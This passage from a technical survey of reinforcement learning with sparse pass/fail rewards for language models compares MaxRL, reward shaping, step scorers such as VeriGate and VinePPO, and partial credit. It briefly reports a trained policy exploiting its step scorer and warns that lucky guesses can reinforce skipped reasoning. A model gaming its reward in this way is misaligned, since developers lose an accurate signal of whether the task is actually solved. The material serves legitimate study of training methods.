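If the group contains no correct answer, k is zero and Tajwar and colleagues set the estimate to zero. They state plainly that such prompts may receive no gradient. The average of the MaxRL estimate is therefore not quite a, but a multiplied by the chance of at least one success:

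(1 − (1 − p)^N) × a

At p = 0.01 with eight answers, this is 0.077 × a, compared with 0.01 × a for REINFORCE. As N grows, it approaches the full gradient of log p. Sampling more answers per prompt therefore changes what MaxRL optimizes and also makes the estimate less noisy.

Tajwar and colleagues explain this in terms of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, where k can now be any positive whole number. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on for every k. REINFORCE uses only the first term of this sum, while MaxRL with N answers uses the first N.

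In practice, the method also subtracts the group's average score function to reduce noise. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group mean. With one success in eight, the correct answer gets (1 − 1/8)/(1/8) = 7, and each wrong answer gets −1. The subtraction would push down every answer in a group where all rewards are zero, but the method skips it there because this is simpler and worked better.

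The table gives each prompt's weight relative to a prompt at p = 0.5, averaged over all groups, including those with no correct answer.

| Success probability | GRPO, 8 answers | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, 8 answers | MaxRL, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 | 16 | 3.5 | 500 |

With eight answers per prompt, MaxRL can't distinguish a prompt the model solves once in a hundred tries from one it solves once in a thousand, because nearly every mixed group for either prompt contains exactly one success. *SERA* (2026) identifies the same limit and proposes sampling more answers for prompts with low success rates.

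For a single hard prompt, MaxRL does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio much either. When Np is small, a group almost always has zero or one correct answer, and the basic MaxRL estimate is then N times the REINFORCE estimate. MaxRL helps by changing how the update is divided between prompts.

### How well does MaxRL work?

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could compute the gradient of log p exactly. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched training on the exact gradient of log p.

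They then trained a model with three million parameters on a million different mazes. They first gave it a short supervised phase so that it would sometimes succeed. After 9,000 steps, RLOO with 128 answers per maze performed worse than MaxRL with four, and GRPO with 128 performed worse than MaxRL with 16.

On GSM8K, MaxRL improved more slowly at first. RLOO and GRPO reached their best average accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. Pass@k fell sharply under RLOO and GRPO, but much less under MaxRL.

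The most realistic test used two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and about 50,000 mathematics problems. The models trained for 1,000 steps with 16 answers per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, and in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's. With a perfect checker to select correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models. They also produced at least one correct answer on a larger share of the problems during training, so progress on hard problems they sometimes solved may have helped them with others.

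Other results are less clear. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with further training on text, REINFORCE ended with slightly higher accuracy on mathematics than MaxRL (24.81% against 23.99%), but MaxRL did better when the model had 32 attempts. This roughly fits the two objectives, since REINFORCE directly maximizes the average success rate, while MaxRL gives up some of it for success on more problems. *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but only from early runs without a controlled comparison.

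MaxRL's gains in coverage are convincing for the models tested, but in all of these tasks some samples already succeeded at the start of training. The method also requires rewards of 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to reward models or partial credit.

### A few answers can dominate the batch

Giving hard prompts more weight also amplifies their noise. If score functions have equal length and point in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of a group's update is proportional to the sum of its squared advantages.

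| Method | Correct answer, one success in eight | Each wrong answer | Sum of squares, one success | Sum of squares, four successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean only | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 2 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 8 | 8 |
| MaxRL | 7 | −1 | 56 | 8 |

GRPO gives every mixed group the same sum of squared advantages. With MaxRL and eight answers per prompt, a group with a single success has seven times the sum of an evenly split one. If a batch contains 20 evenly split groups and three with a single success, those three produce just over half of the scatter. With 128 answers per prompt, a group with a single success would have 127 times the sum of an evenly split one. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL's gradient still became more stable as they sampled more answers. Decugis and colleagues conclude that focusing on hard problems makes updates more informative but increases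 their variance.

The danger is greater if the rare success is a lucky guess. The update can then reinforce skipping the reasoning, as it did with the geometry problem, and a larger weight would reinforce it faster. Developers who use a reward model can apply a bounded transformation to its scores so that one extreme score doesn't dominate, but a checker gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution.

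### Clipping limits the benefit

PPO and GRPO often clip the increase in a token's probability at 20%. A token that started at 0.01 is therefore not pushed any higher after reaching about 0.012, whether its advantage is 1 or 100. The first update from each batch can still overshoot this limit, because clipping takes effect only after the policy has changed.

Many training setups also limit the length of the gradient for the whole batch. If one heavily weighted answer pushes the gradient over the limit, the optimizer scales down the entire gradient, including the other prompts' contributions. Tajwar and colleagues avoided PPO's ratio clipping by sampling new answers for every update and left PPO-style training to future work.

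### Large negative weights

If a correct answer earns 100 and the algorithm subtracts the group mean, one success in a group of eight gives each wrong answer a weight of −12.5. A running average shared by all prompts can be worse. For the model that solves 30% of all problems, every failure on a hard prompt would get a weight of −30, compared with −0.3 when a correct answer earns 1. Normalizing the weights shrinks these numbers, but not relative to the rest of the batch.

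Negative weights need more care than positive ones. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit approaches zero as the token's probability approaches 1, so positive updates weaken as they succeed, but the slope approaches 1 as the probability approaches 0, so negative updates keep their full strength. Wrong answers also contain many ordinary words and sound steps that correct answers need. Negative updates to a token stop once the model no longer samples it, but a large enough weight can suppress a useful token in one step.

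Decugis and colleagues tested a milder form of this on 25,000 competitive programming problems, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They increased the weight of failures relative to successes. The models learned quickly at first, but then their reward fell, their answers became less varied, and ordinary GRPO caught up. In the smaller model, up to 90% of the change from training was in the output layer, and most of it pointed in a single direction. They suggest that wrong answers differ so much that their individual effects cancel, leaving mainly a general push away from tokens that aren't code. They didn't measure whether the text remained readable.

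Giving successes too much weight made the policy settle quickly on a narrow set of answers. Decugis and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training. Early on, they balance the weights on successes and failures and focus on hard problems. Later, they give more weight to failures and to medium-difficulty problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this schedule reached its best accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting.

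## Can rewards for intermediate steps supply the missing signal?

A checker that looks only at the final answer gives no credit for the good steps in a failed solution. Rewarding those steps can give the model something to learn from even when every answer in a group fails. However, the information about which steps are good must then come from somewhere other than the model's own attempts at the problem, because when all of them fail, every step gets a value of zero.

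### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to make learning faster, but careless shaping changes what the model learns. If every line containing an equation earned 0.1, for example, the best policy might be to write equations until the length limit. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form, called potential-based.

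A potential Φ is a function that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so the potential is a score for a partial answer. It could be an estimate of the probability that the partial answer will lead to a correct one. A step, such as one line of a solution, takes the text from state s to state s′ and earns the extra reward

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

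The general formula multiplies Φ(s′) by a discount factor, which is 1 here. Suppose an answer has n steps, and write s0 for the prompt alone and sn for the finished answer. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + [Φ(sn) − Φ(sn−1)] = Φ(sn) − Φ(s0)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If finished answers have a potential of zero, the total reward, including the checker's reward R, is

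R − Φ(s0)

Since Φ(s0) depends only on the prompt, shaping lowers the total reward for every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues prove this for decision problems in general. They also show that, without more knowledge of the problem, any other added reward may make a worse policy score highest.

If finished answers had different potentials, the total would include Φ(sn), and some wrong answers would earn more than others. This partial credit would change the objective.

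### Shaping works as a baseline

The same calculation shows that this kind of shaping adds little. Whole-text REINFORCE multiplies the score function by the total reward, which is now R − Φ(s0), so shaping only adds Φ(s0) as a baseline for that prompt. In RLOO and GRPO, even this baseline has no effect, because all answers in a group share the same Φ(s0), which cancels when the algorithm subtracts an average of the group's rewards.

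The token-by-token version of REINFORCE weights each step by the sum of all rewards from that step onward, known as the reward-to-go. For step t, the potentials cancel in the same way and leave

R − Φ(st−1)

Here the potential acts as a separate baseline for each position. It depends only on the text before the step, so it again leaves the average update unchanged. A good potential can therefore reduce the noise in the gradient estimate, but it can't make a tiny exact gradient larger.

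Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for algorithms that learn a value for each action in each state. Adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial values. A potential can therefore give the algorithm prior knowledge about which states are promising.

Shaping gives the model an earlier signal only if the algorithm ignores or discounts later rewards, so that the potentials no longer cancel completely. If it ignores all later rewards, it weights each step only by that step's own reward, Φ(st) − Φ(st−1).

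### A failed answer in three steps

Suppose the potential is 0.01 at the prompt, 0.05 after the first step of an answer, and 0.4 after the second. The third step contains a mistake and ends the answer. The finished answer earns 0 from the checker and has a potential of 0. The table shows the weight of each step under three rules. In the last column, each later step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

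| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Own reward only | All rewards from this step on | Later rewards discounted by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.115 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | +0.35 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The three step rewards add up to −0.01, which is the checker's reward of 0 minus the prompt's potential of 0.01. If each step is weighted by its full reward-to-go, the update lowers the probability of all three steps, including the two good ones. If each step is weighted by only its own reward, the update raises the probability of the two good steps and lowers that of the mistake.

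These rules agree on average if the potentials are the policy's true success probabilities. After step 2 the policy succeeds 40% of the time. The reward-to-go for step 2 is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 when it succeeds and −0.05 when it fails. The average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × (−0.05) = 0.35, which is the step's own reward. The reward-to-go depends on how the rest of the answer turns out. With an accurate potential, the step's own reward is the average of the reward-to-go over all possible endings.

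An inaccurate potential introduces an error that more samples cannot remove. Suppose the text after step 2 looks promising but leads to a correct answer only 1% of the time. The correct weight for step 2 is then 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, but the step gets a weight of +0.35 whenever the policy writes it. With the full reward-to-go, the weight would still average −0.04, because the potential is used only as a baseline.

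PPO usually falls between the two extremes. It uses its critic's predictions as potentials and discounts later rewards by a factor λ for each token. The typical range for λ is 0.9 to 0.95, according to He and colleagues. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its full value, so the critic's accuracy is very important. They warn that the critic's predictions are inaccurate early in training.

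### Whole-text rewards are already correct on average

One objection to step rewards is that a reward for the whole text can be enough. He and colleagues proved that it gives an unbiased gradient if it equals the suitably discounted sum of hidden token rewards. Their proof relies on the same property that makes baselines harmless. In the exact gradient, a token's weight is the expected sum of the hidden rewards from that token onward. The rewards of earlier tokens are already fixed, so adding them to the weight doesn't change the expected gradient. The weight then becomes the expected reward of the whole text, which the sampled text's reward estimates without bias, so the individual token rewards don't need to be known.

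The theorem doesn't address how noisy this estimate is. In the example above, the expected reward after step 2 is 0.4, but any single answer earns either 0 or 1. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single sampled text leaves "an apparent margin of error". They also propose an algorithm, TRePO, which samples extra continuations at selected positions and weights each token by the change in expected reward. They expect it to give smoother updates than GRPO, which uses the same baseline at every position.

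The theorem doesn't help with all-zero groups either. If the policy never succeeds, the exact gradient of the expected reward is zero, so an estimate of zero is accurate and the model learns nothing. The assumption about hidden rewards also excludes the case where good steps in a failed solution have value of their own, because the whole-text reward would have to include that value, and a checker that returns 0 leaves it out.

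*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) also supports the view that whole-text rewards contain some step-level information, but only when the rewards are not all zero. It proves that when several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect gives that shared beginning their average reward. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights every token equally. If two answers share a first step and only one is correct, that step effectively earns 0.5. In an all-zero group, every such average is zero.

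*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a reward model's score for an answer among its sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares add up to the original score, so every sentence gets zero when the score is zero. The paper also argues that very fine divisions can amplify noise in the score, because people judge answers more by their claims and sentences than by single tokens.

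### Estimating step values from continuations

To use potentials, a developer needs a value for each partial answer. One way to get it is a Monte Carlo estimate, in which the policy finishes the partial answer several times and the developer counts how often the completions succeed. This is easy with text because the model can continue from any partial answer.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* to estimate a value after each word when training a model to paraphrase sentences. Their reward was a graded score from a learned evaluator, so even imperfect paraphrases could receive different rewards.

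Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, apply it to mathematical reasoning with rewards of 0 and 1. For each step in a sampled answer, their method does the following:

- The policy writes K new continuations from the point just before the step and K from the point just after it.
- The fraction of correct continuations at each point is the estimated value there.
- The step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage.

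The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the policy update uses the original answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues show that the gradient is unbiased for any K ≥ 1, because the value before the step acts as a baseline and the estimated value after it is correct on average.

A larger K reduces the noise. In the example, the true values before and after step 2 are 0.05 and 0.4. With K = 1, the estimated advantage has a standard deviation of 0.54, slightly more than the 0.49 of the full reward-to-go with a perfect baseline. With K = 8, the standard deviation falls to 0.19.

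Kazemnejad and colleagues first examined PPO's critic, which is supposed to provide these values without extra samples. They found that its predictions were often wrong and that it ranked alternative steps barely better than chance. They also found that most steps hardly changed the probability of success, so a method that gives all tokens in an answer the same weight applies much of its update to steps that made little difference.

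They then trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, two models specialized in mathematics, on MATH and GSM8K. Each training run used eight answers per question and eight passes through the data. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its extra continuations made each training step slower, but it matched the other methods' best accuracy in fewer steps and as little as a third of the time. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

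This is good evidence that better step values help when a model succeeds some of the time. But both models had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the training problems, so the experiments provide little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

### When no continuation succeeds

If every continuation from every point fails, all the estimated values are zero. Each step's advantage is then 0 − 0 = 0, so the group gives no gradient, just as it would with a whole-text reward.

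Continuations can still produce a correct answer when all the original answers were wrong. If the policy reaches a partial answer from which it succeeds 40% of the time, eight continuations include at least one correct answer 98% of the time. But a policy that rarely succeeds rarely reaches such a partial answer. If a fraction f of its answers reach one, the overall success probability p is at least 0.4 × f. With p = 0.01, f can be at most 0.025, or one answer in 40. With p = 0.001, it is at most one in 400.

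The extra continuations also use compute that could have produced new answers. Suppose the developer samples eight continuations from each of ten points in an answer, and the policy's chance of success is 0.001 at each point. The 80 continuations have a 7.7% chance of including a success, the same as 80 new answers. Continuing from partial answers is better only where the steps so far have made success more likely.

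*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about step rewards in general. The exact policy gradient already weights each step by how much that step changes the policy's own probability of success, so adding this change as a separate reward does not alter the update's direction. When the policy nearly always fails, the change is also close to zero. A useful step reward for problems like these has to come from another model, from human labels or from what a scorer has learned on other problems.

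### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a second policy, which they call the prover. A step's reward is the change in the prover's probability of reaching the correct answer. Suppose the prover succeeds 20% of the time from the prompt, 60% after first step A and 10% after an alternative first step B. Step A then earns +0.4 and step B earns −0.1, even if the policy being trained fails after either one.

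The most capable prover is not necessarily the best one. A very strong prover can solve the problem after almost any step, even one that only restates the question, while a very weak prover fails after almost any step. In both cases, the prover's success probability barely changes. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover should distinguish between the policy's steps while broadly agreeing with the policy about which ones are useful. They found that a prover weaker than the policy could still improve the policy.

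One of their provers samples K answers from the policy and keeps a correct one if there is one. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When a step raises p from 0.01 to 0.05, the success probability of the prover with K = 4 rises from 0.04 to 0.19, so the step reward is 0.15 instead of the 0.04 it would be with K = 1. With K = 1,000, the prover succeeds almost every time both before and after the step, so the reward is close to zero. If p is zero both before and after the step, the reward is zero for every K.

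The prover's progress is a difference of potentials. If each step also received the prover's progress on all later steps, the potentials would cancel and leave only the checker's reward and a baseline. Setlur and colleagues avoid this cancellation by adding only the step's own progress, multiplied by a constant α, to the usual outcome reward. Good steps in failed answers then receive a signal, but the update no longer follows the exact gradient of the success probability.

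Running the prover at every step would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model, called a process advantage verifier, to predict the prover's progress. They tested the approach on mathematics problems with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with these step rewards needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with a model that scored only the complete answer, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier step scorers trained on automatically generated labels had improved on whole-answer scorers by only 1% to 2%.

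They also report that during training the model solved hard problems it had failed to solve after supervised fine-tuning, even with a very large number of samples. This is the most encouraging result here for problems where success is rare, because the step rewards seem to have led the policy to answers it could hardly have found by sampling. But the benefit depends on the task and the scorer, and step rewards failed in a graph-search test described later.

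### A step scorer for groups that fail

Many developers use a ready-made process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution. People can label the training steps, but this is expensive, so developers often generate the labels from a model's continuations of those steps. Because the reward model has learned from other solutions, it can score steps in a problem that the policy never solves. It also makes mistakes, which the policy can learn to exploit.

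VeriGate, the method by Agrawal and colleagues, limits this risk by using the scorer only when the checker gives no information. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. If all answers are wrong, it scores every step and gives each step the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the answer. It normalizes each sum by subtracting the mean of the sums over all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Each step's normalized sum is the advantage for every token in that step.

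They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with eight answers per prompt and compared several ways of combining the checker and the scorer. The table gives accuracy in percent. AMC is an American mathematics competition, and the last column is the unweighted average over six mathematics tests.

| Method | Reward in mixed groups | Reward in all-zero groups | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
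| GRPO | checker | none | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | checker | none | 44.4 | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| Scorer only, one score per answer | scorer | scorer | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Scorer only, step by step | scorer | scorer | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Checker first, one score per answer | checker | scorer | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate | checker | scorer, step by step | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

The comparison strongly supports giving the checker priority over the scorer. Using the scorer alone reduced accuracy, drastically when the step scores were multiplied into one score per answer. The evidence for step-level rewards is weaker. Using the checker first and falling back on one score per answer achieved about two thirds of VeriGate's gain over GRPO. Dr. GRPO, which uses no scorer, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate's average and did better on MATH-500.

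Agrawal and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of the relative gains on each test. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the 12% comes from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

VeriGate's sums are not potential-based and can favour long answers. Suppose a group has one four-step answer and one two-step answer, and the scorer gives every step 0.5. The first step of the longer answer then has a sum of 2 and an advantage of about +1.7, while the first step of the shorter answer has a sum of 1 and an advantage of about −0.2. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum leaves the advantages unchanged. The result doesn't apply to a scorer that gives every step a bonus, because the bonus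 raises the sums of longer answers more.

The scorer was also much less reliable on harder problems, where VeriGate most depends on it. Its scores roughly matched the correctness of answers to MATH-500, but many correct answers to the harder DAPO problems received low scores.

In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model with GRPO for one pass through MATH and selected the 2,969 problems on which all its answers still failed. They then trained on these problems alone. GRPO reached 20.0% on MATH-500 and VeriGate 35.0%, so the step rewards made a large difference to accuracy on other problems. But the checker's reward on the hard problems stayed close to zero with both methods, so the step rewards did not teach the model to solve them. They may have taught it better habits, or prevented damage from the few successes that GRPO had to learn from.

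In the same setting, the policy trained on one score per answer clearly exploited its scorer. It received an average of 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from a different one, Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy received 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two scorers. Both policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared VeriGate with TreeRPO, which derives its step values from the policy's own continuations. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, VeriGate averaged 39.8% on three tests and TreeRPO averaged 37.2%. VeriGate did better on the 2024 AIME but slightly worse on MATH-500, so this is only modest evidence for using an outside scorer.

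### A judge that looks for the first error

A model that can locate the first mistake in a solution could also distinguish nearly correct attempts from hopeless ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with their company's judge, a model with 26 billion parameters. For an answer with n steps, the judge gives a probability q(k) that the first error is in step k and a probability q(none) that there is no error. They define the answer's progress as the expected fraction of steps before the first error:

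progress = q(none) + Σ q(k) × (k − 1)/n

If an answer has five steps and the judge assigns 80% probability to an error in step 4 and 20% to no error, the progress is 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/5 = 0.68.

To check whether the judge finds real errors, they took 800 failed answers by Qwen3-1.7B and had that model continue each one four times from just before the step the judge had flagged and four times from just after it. The model recovered in 13.3% of attempts without the flagged step and in 6.9% with it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% without the step and 9.7% with it. The judge's flags were therefore informative about failed answers.

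They then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps on the 1,758 MATH problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts, using three rewards. The answer-key reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward from the judge alone combined its estimated probability that the final answer was correct with the progress score. The combined reward was 1 for answers that were correct according to the key and half the progress score for all others. Although the judge evaluates steps, each answer received a single number as its reward. The table gives accuracy in percent.

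| Reward | MATH-500 | Hardest level of MATH-500 | Training problems, last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 44.8 | – |
| Judge alone | 74.1 | 48.9 | 19.6 |
| Answer key | 75.3 | 50.6 | 23.0 |
| Answer key and progress | 75.7 | 52.1 | 21.6 |

Training with the judge alone improved the model, but it scored 1.2 points lower on MATH-500 than training with the answer key. With one run per reward, neither this gap nor the combined reward's 0.4-point advantage is statistically significant. Agnihotri and Kapoor still consider the 1.2-point gap real, because accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the judge. When they trained on all 5,584 MATH problems instead, a reward based only on the judge's estimate for the final answer reached 76.8%, against 76.9% for the answer key.

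The difference probably arose because the judge was overconfident on hard problems. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the judge on answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and they suggest recalibrating it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

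The answer key also provided a useful signal in this test. The untrained model had solved 935 of the 1,758 problems at least once in eight attempts, so many groups contained a correct answer. The results don't isolate the problems on which it always failed. Training with the judge alone made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the share of MATH-500 problems that it solved at least once in four attempts stayed at about 85%.

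## Should partly correct text earn partial reward?

With an all-or-nothing reward, a program that passes nine of ten unit tests earns the same zero as one that doesn't run. Developers can instead reward a finished answer for the share of tests it passes, constraints it meets or rubric items it satisfies. This partial credit gives the model something to learn from when every answer in a group fails, but it can also teach the model to keep writing answers that are only partly correct. It has worked best as a temporary aid on problems the model never solved by itself.

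### What changes in a group that fails

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task with ten tests, and none passes all ten. With an all-or-nothing reward, every program earns zero and the group gives no gradient. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.26, and GRPO gives these advantages:

| Tests passed | Number of programs | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, share of tests |
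|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | +2.12 |

Partial credit changes the objective, unlike potential-based shaping. A policy that always passes eight of the ten tests never solves the task, yet its expected reward is 0.8, higher than the 0.5 for a policy that passes all ten half the time and none otherwise. A policy that always passes every test is best under both partial and all-or-nothing reward, so the main danger is that training gets stuck before reaching it.

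The expected share of tests passed is the average of the individual tests' pass probabilities. In the exact gradient, the term for a test that the model passes with probability q contains the factor q(1 − q), so partial credit mainly teaches the model to pass tests that it already passes fairly often. The hardest test, on which full success depends, still contributes little.

### Why likely answers gain first

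Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers. In the simplest version of their model, there is one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers, and each answer has its own logit. As with the tokens in the translation simulation, the exact gradient changes the logit of answer y at the speed

π(y) × (R(y) − J)

where J is the expected reward. A common answer with a small advantage can therefore gain faster than a rare answer with a large one.

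Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.05, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.5, and three bad answers each earn −1 and have a probability of 0.15. The expected reward is 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0, so each answer's advantage equals its reward. If the mediocre answer earned −1 instead, the expected reward would be −0.9, and the advantages would be 1.9 for the best answer and −0.1 for the others. The table shows how fast logits and probabilities change at the start of training.

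| Answer | Logit, mediocre earns 0.8 | Probability, mediocre earns 0.8 | Logit, mediocre earns −1 | Probability, mediocre earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.05 | −0.004 | +0.095 | +0.006 |
| Mediocre | +0.40 | +0.133 | −0.05 | −0.012 |
| Each bad answer | −0.15 | −0.043 | −0.015 | +0.002 |

When the mediocre answer earns 0.8, its logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the best answer becomes less likely even though its logit also rises. When the mediocre answer earns −1, the best answer becomes more likely from the start.

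Shang and colleagues simulated this setting with starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for the best answer. When the mediocre answer earned a reward of 0.8, the policy first concentrated on that answer and stalled, for longer when the best answer started out rarer. When it earned −1, the policy moved directly towards the best answer. They found the same pattern when they estimated the gradient from samples.

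Reward variance at the start of training doesn't predict this result. In the example, the variance is 0.82 when the mediocre answer earns 0.8 and only 0.19 when that answer earns −1. Training stalls because the variance collapses later, once nearly all the probability is on one answer.

### How long can a mediocre answer delay training?

The main theorem by Shang and colleagues compares two training runs, one that uses the true reward and one that gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward instead. The comparison is based on how long each run takes to bring the expected true reward close to the maximum, and in particular above the mediocre answer's reward. The run with the true reward can take longer by any chosen amount of time, provided that the best answer starts out rare enough.

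The proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps and a single prompt. It also assumes orthonormal features, which means that training on one answer does not directly change the logit of another. All answers other than the best and the mediocre one earn the same reward, which is zero or less. If the best answer starts with probability π*, the times are

with the true reward: at least of order (1/π*)^(14/13)

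with the lowest reward for the mediocre answer: at most of order 1/π*

The detailed conditions are strict. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they require the mediocre answer to start with a probability of roughly 92% to 96% and the best answer with less than about one in a million. The guaranteed ratio between the two times also grows slowly, increasing only about threefold when the best answer becomes a million times rarer. The real delay may be longer, since the first expression is only a lower bound, and the simulations stalled even though they were far outside these conditions. But when the best answer is rare, the second run can also take very long, so withholding partial credit does not make that answer easy to learn.

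In the theorem, the mediocre answer has some real value, and rewarding it below that value helps. A corollary covers partial credit for answers with no real value. If only full success counts, a middling reward for a common failure can cause the same kind of delay.

Answers from a real language model share parameters, so their features are not orthonormal. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay is longer when the features of the best and mediocre answers point in opposing directions. When the features are similar, training on the mediocre answer can also make the best one more likely. If they are very similar, the policy may need the partial reward to reach the best answer. A program with one small bug probably has features similar to those of a correct program, but a program built on the wrong algorithm may not.

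### Half a point for each constraint

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model using constraints from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. They built datasets of 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to every prompt in a dataset. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, rewarding it with either half a point for each constraint met or one point only for meeting both.

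The results depended on the starting probabilities:

- When the model met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward could teach it both.
- When the model met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

The pattern was the same with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable in the uneven case. Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because small differences in GPU computation affected which answers the model sampled.

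An appendix also reports uneven pairs for which partial credit taught both constraints quickly. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for some of these pairs but failed for others, often because the model almost never met both constraints at the start. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported representative ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

A simple calculation suggests why uneven pairs can turn out differently. Suppose the model meets the easy constraint with probability 0.9 and the hard one with probability 0.01, and each depends on its own parameter. With partial credit, the exact gradient is 0.045 for the easy constraint and 0.005 for the hard one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it is 0.0009 for the easy constraint and 0.0089 for the hard one. Partial credit therefore focuses training on the easy constraint, but it reduces the hard one's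 gradient by less than half, so the model would still learn both. Training would stall permanently only if the constraints interfered, so that learning to meet the easy one made answers that meet the hard one less likely.

The all-or-nothing reward would probably have failed more often if the runs with Qwen3-1.7B had used fewer than 96 answers per prompt. If 1% of the model's answers meet both constraints, 62% of groups of 96 contain at least one such answer, compared with 8% of groups of eight.

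### The share of unit tests passed

Programming is the most natural use for partial credit, because the share of tests a program passes is already a graded score. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with an all-or-nothing reward on 3,521 training problems. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, and used no penalty for straying from the starting model. The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

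| Model and method | 1 attempt, all-or-nothing | 1 attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
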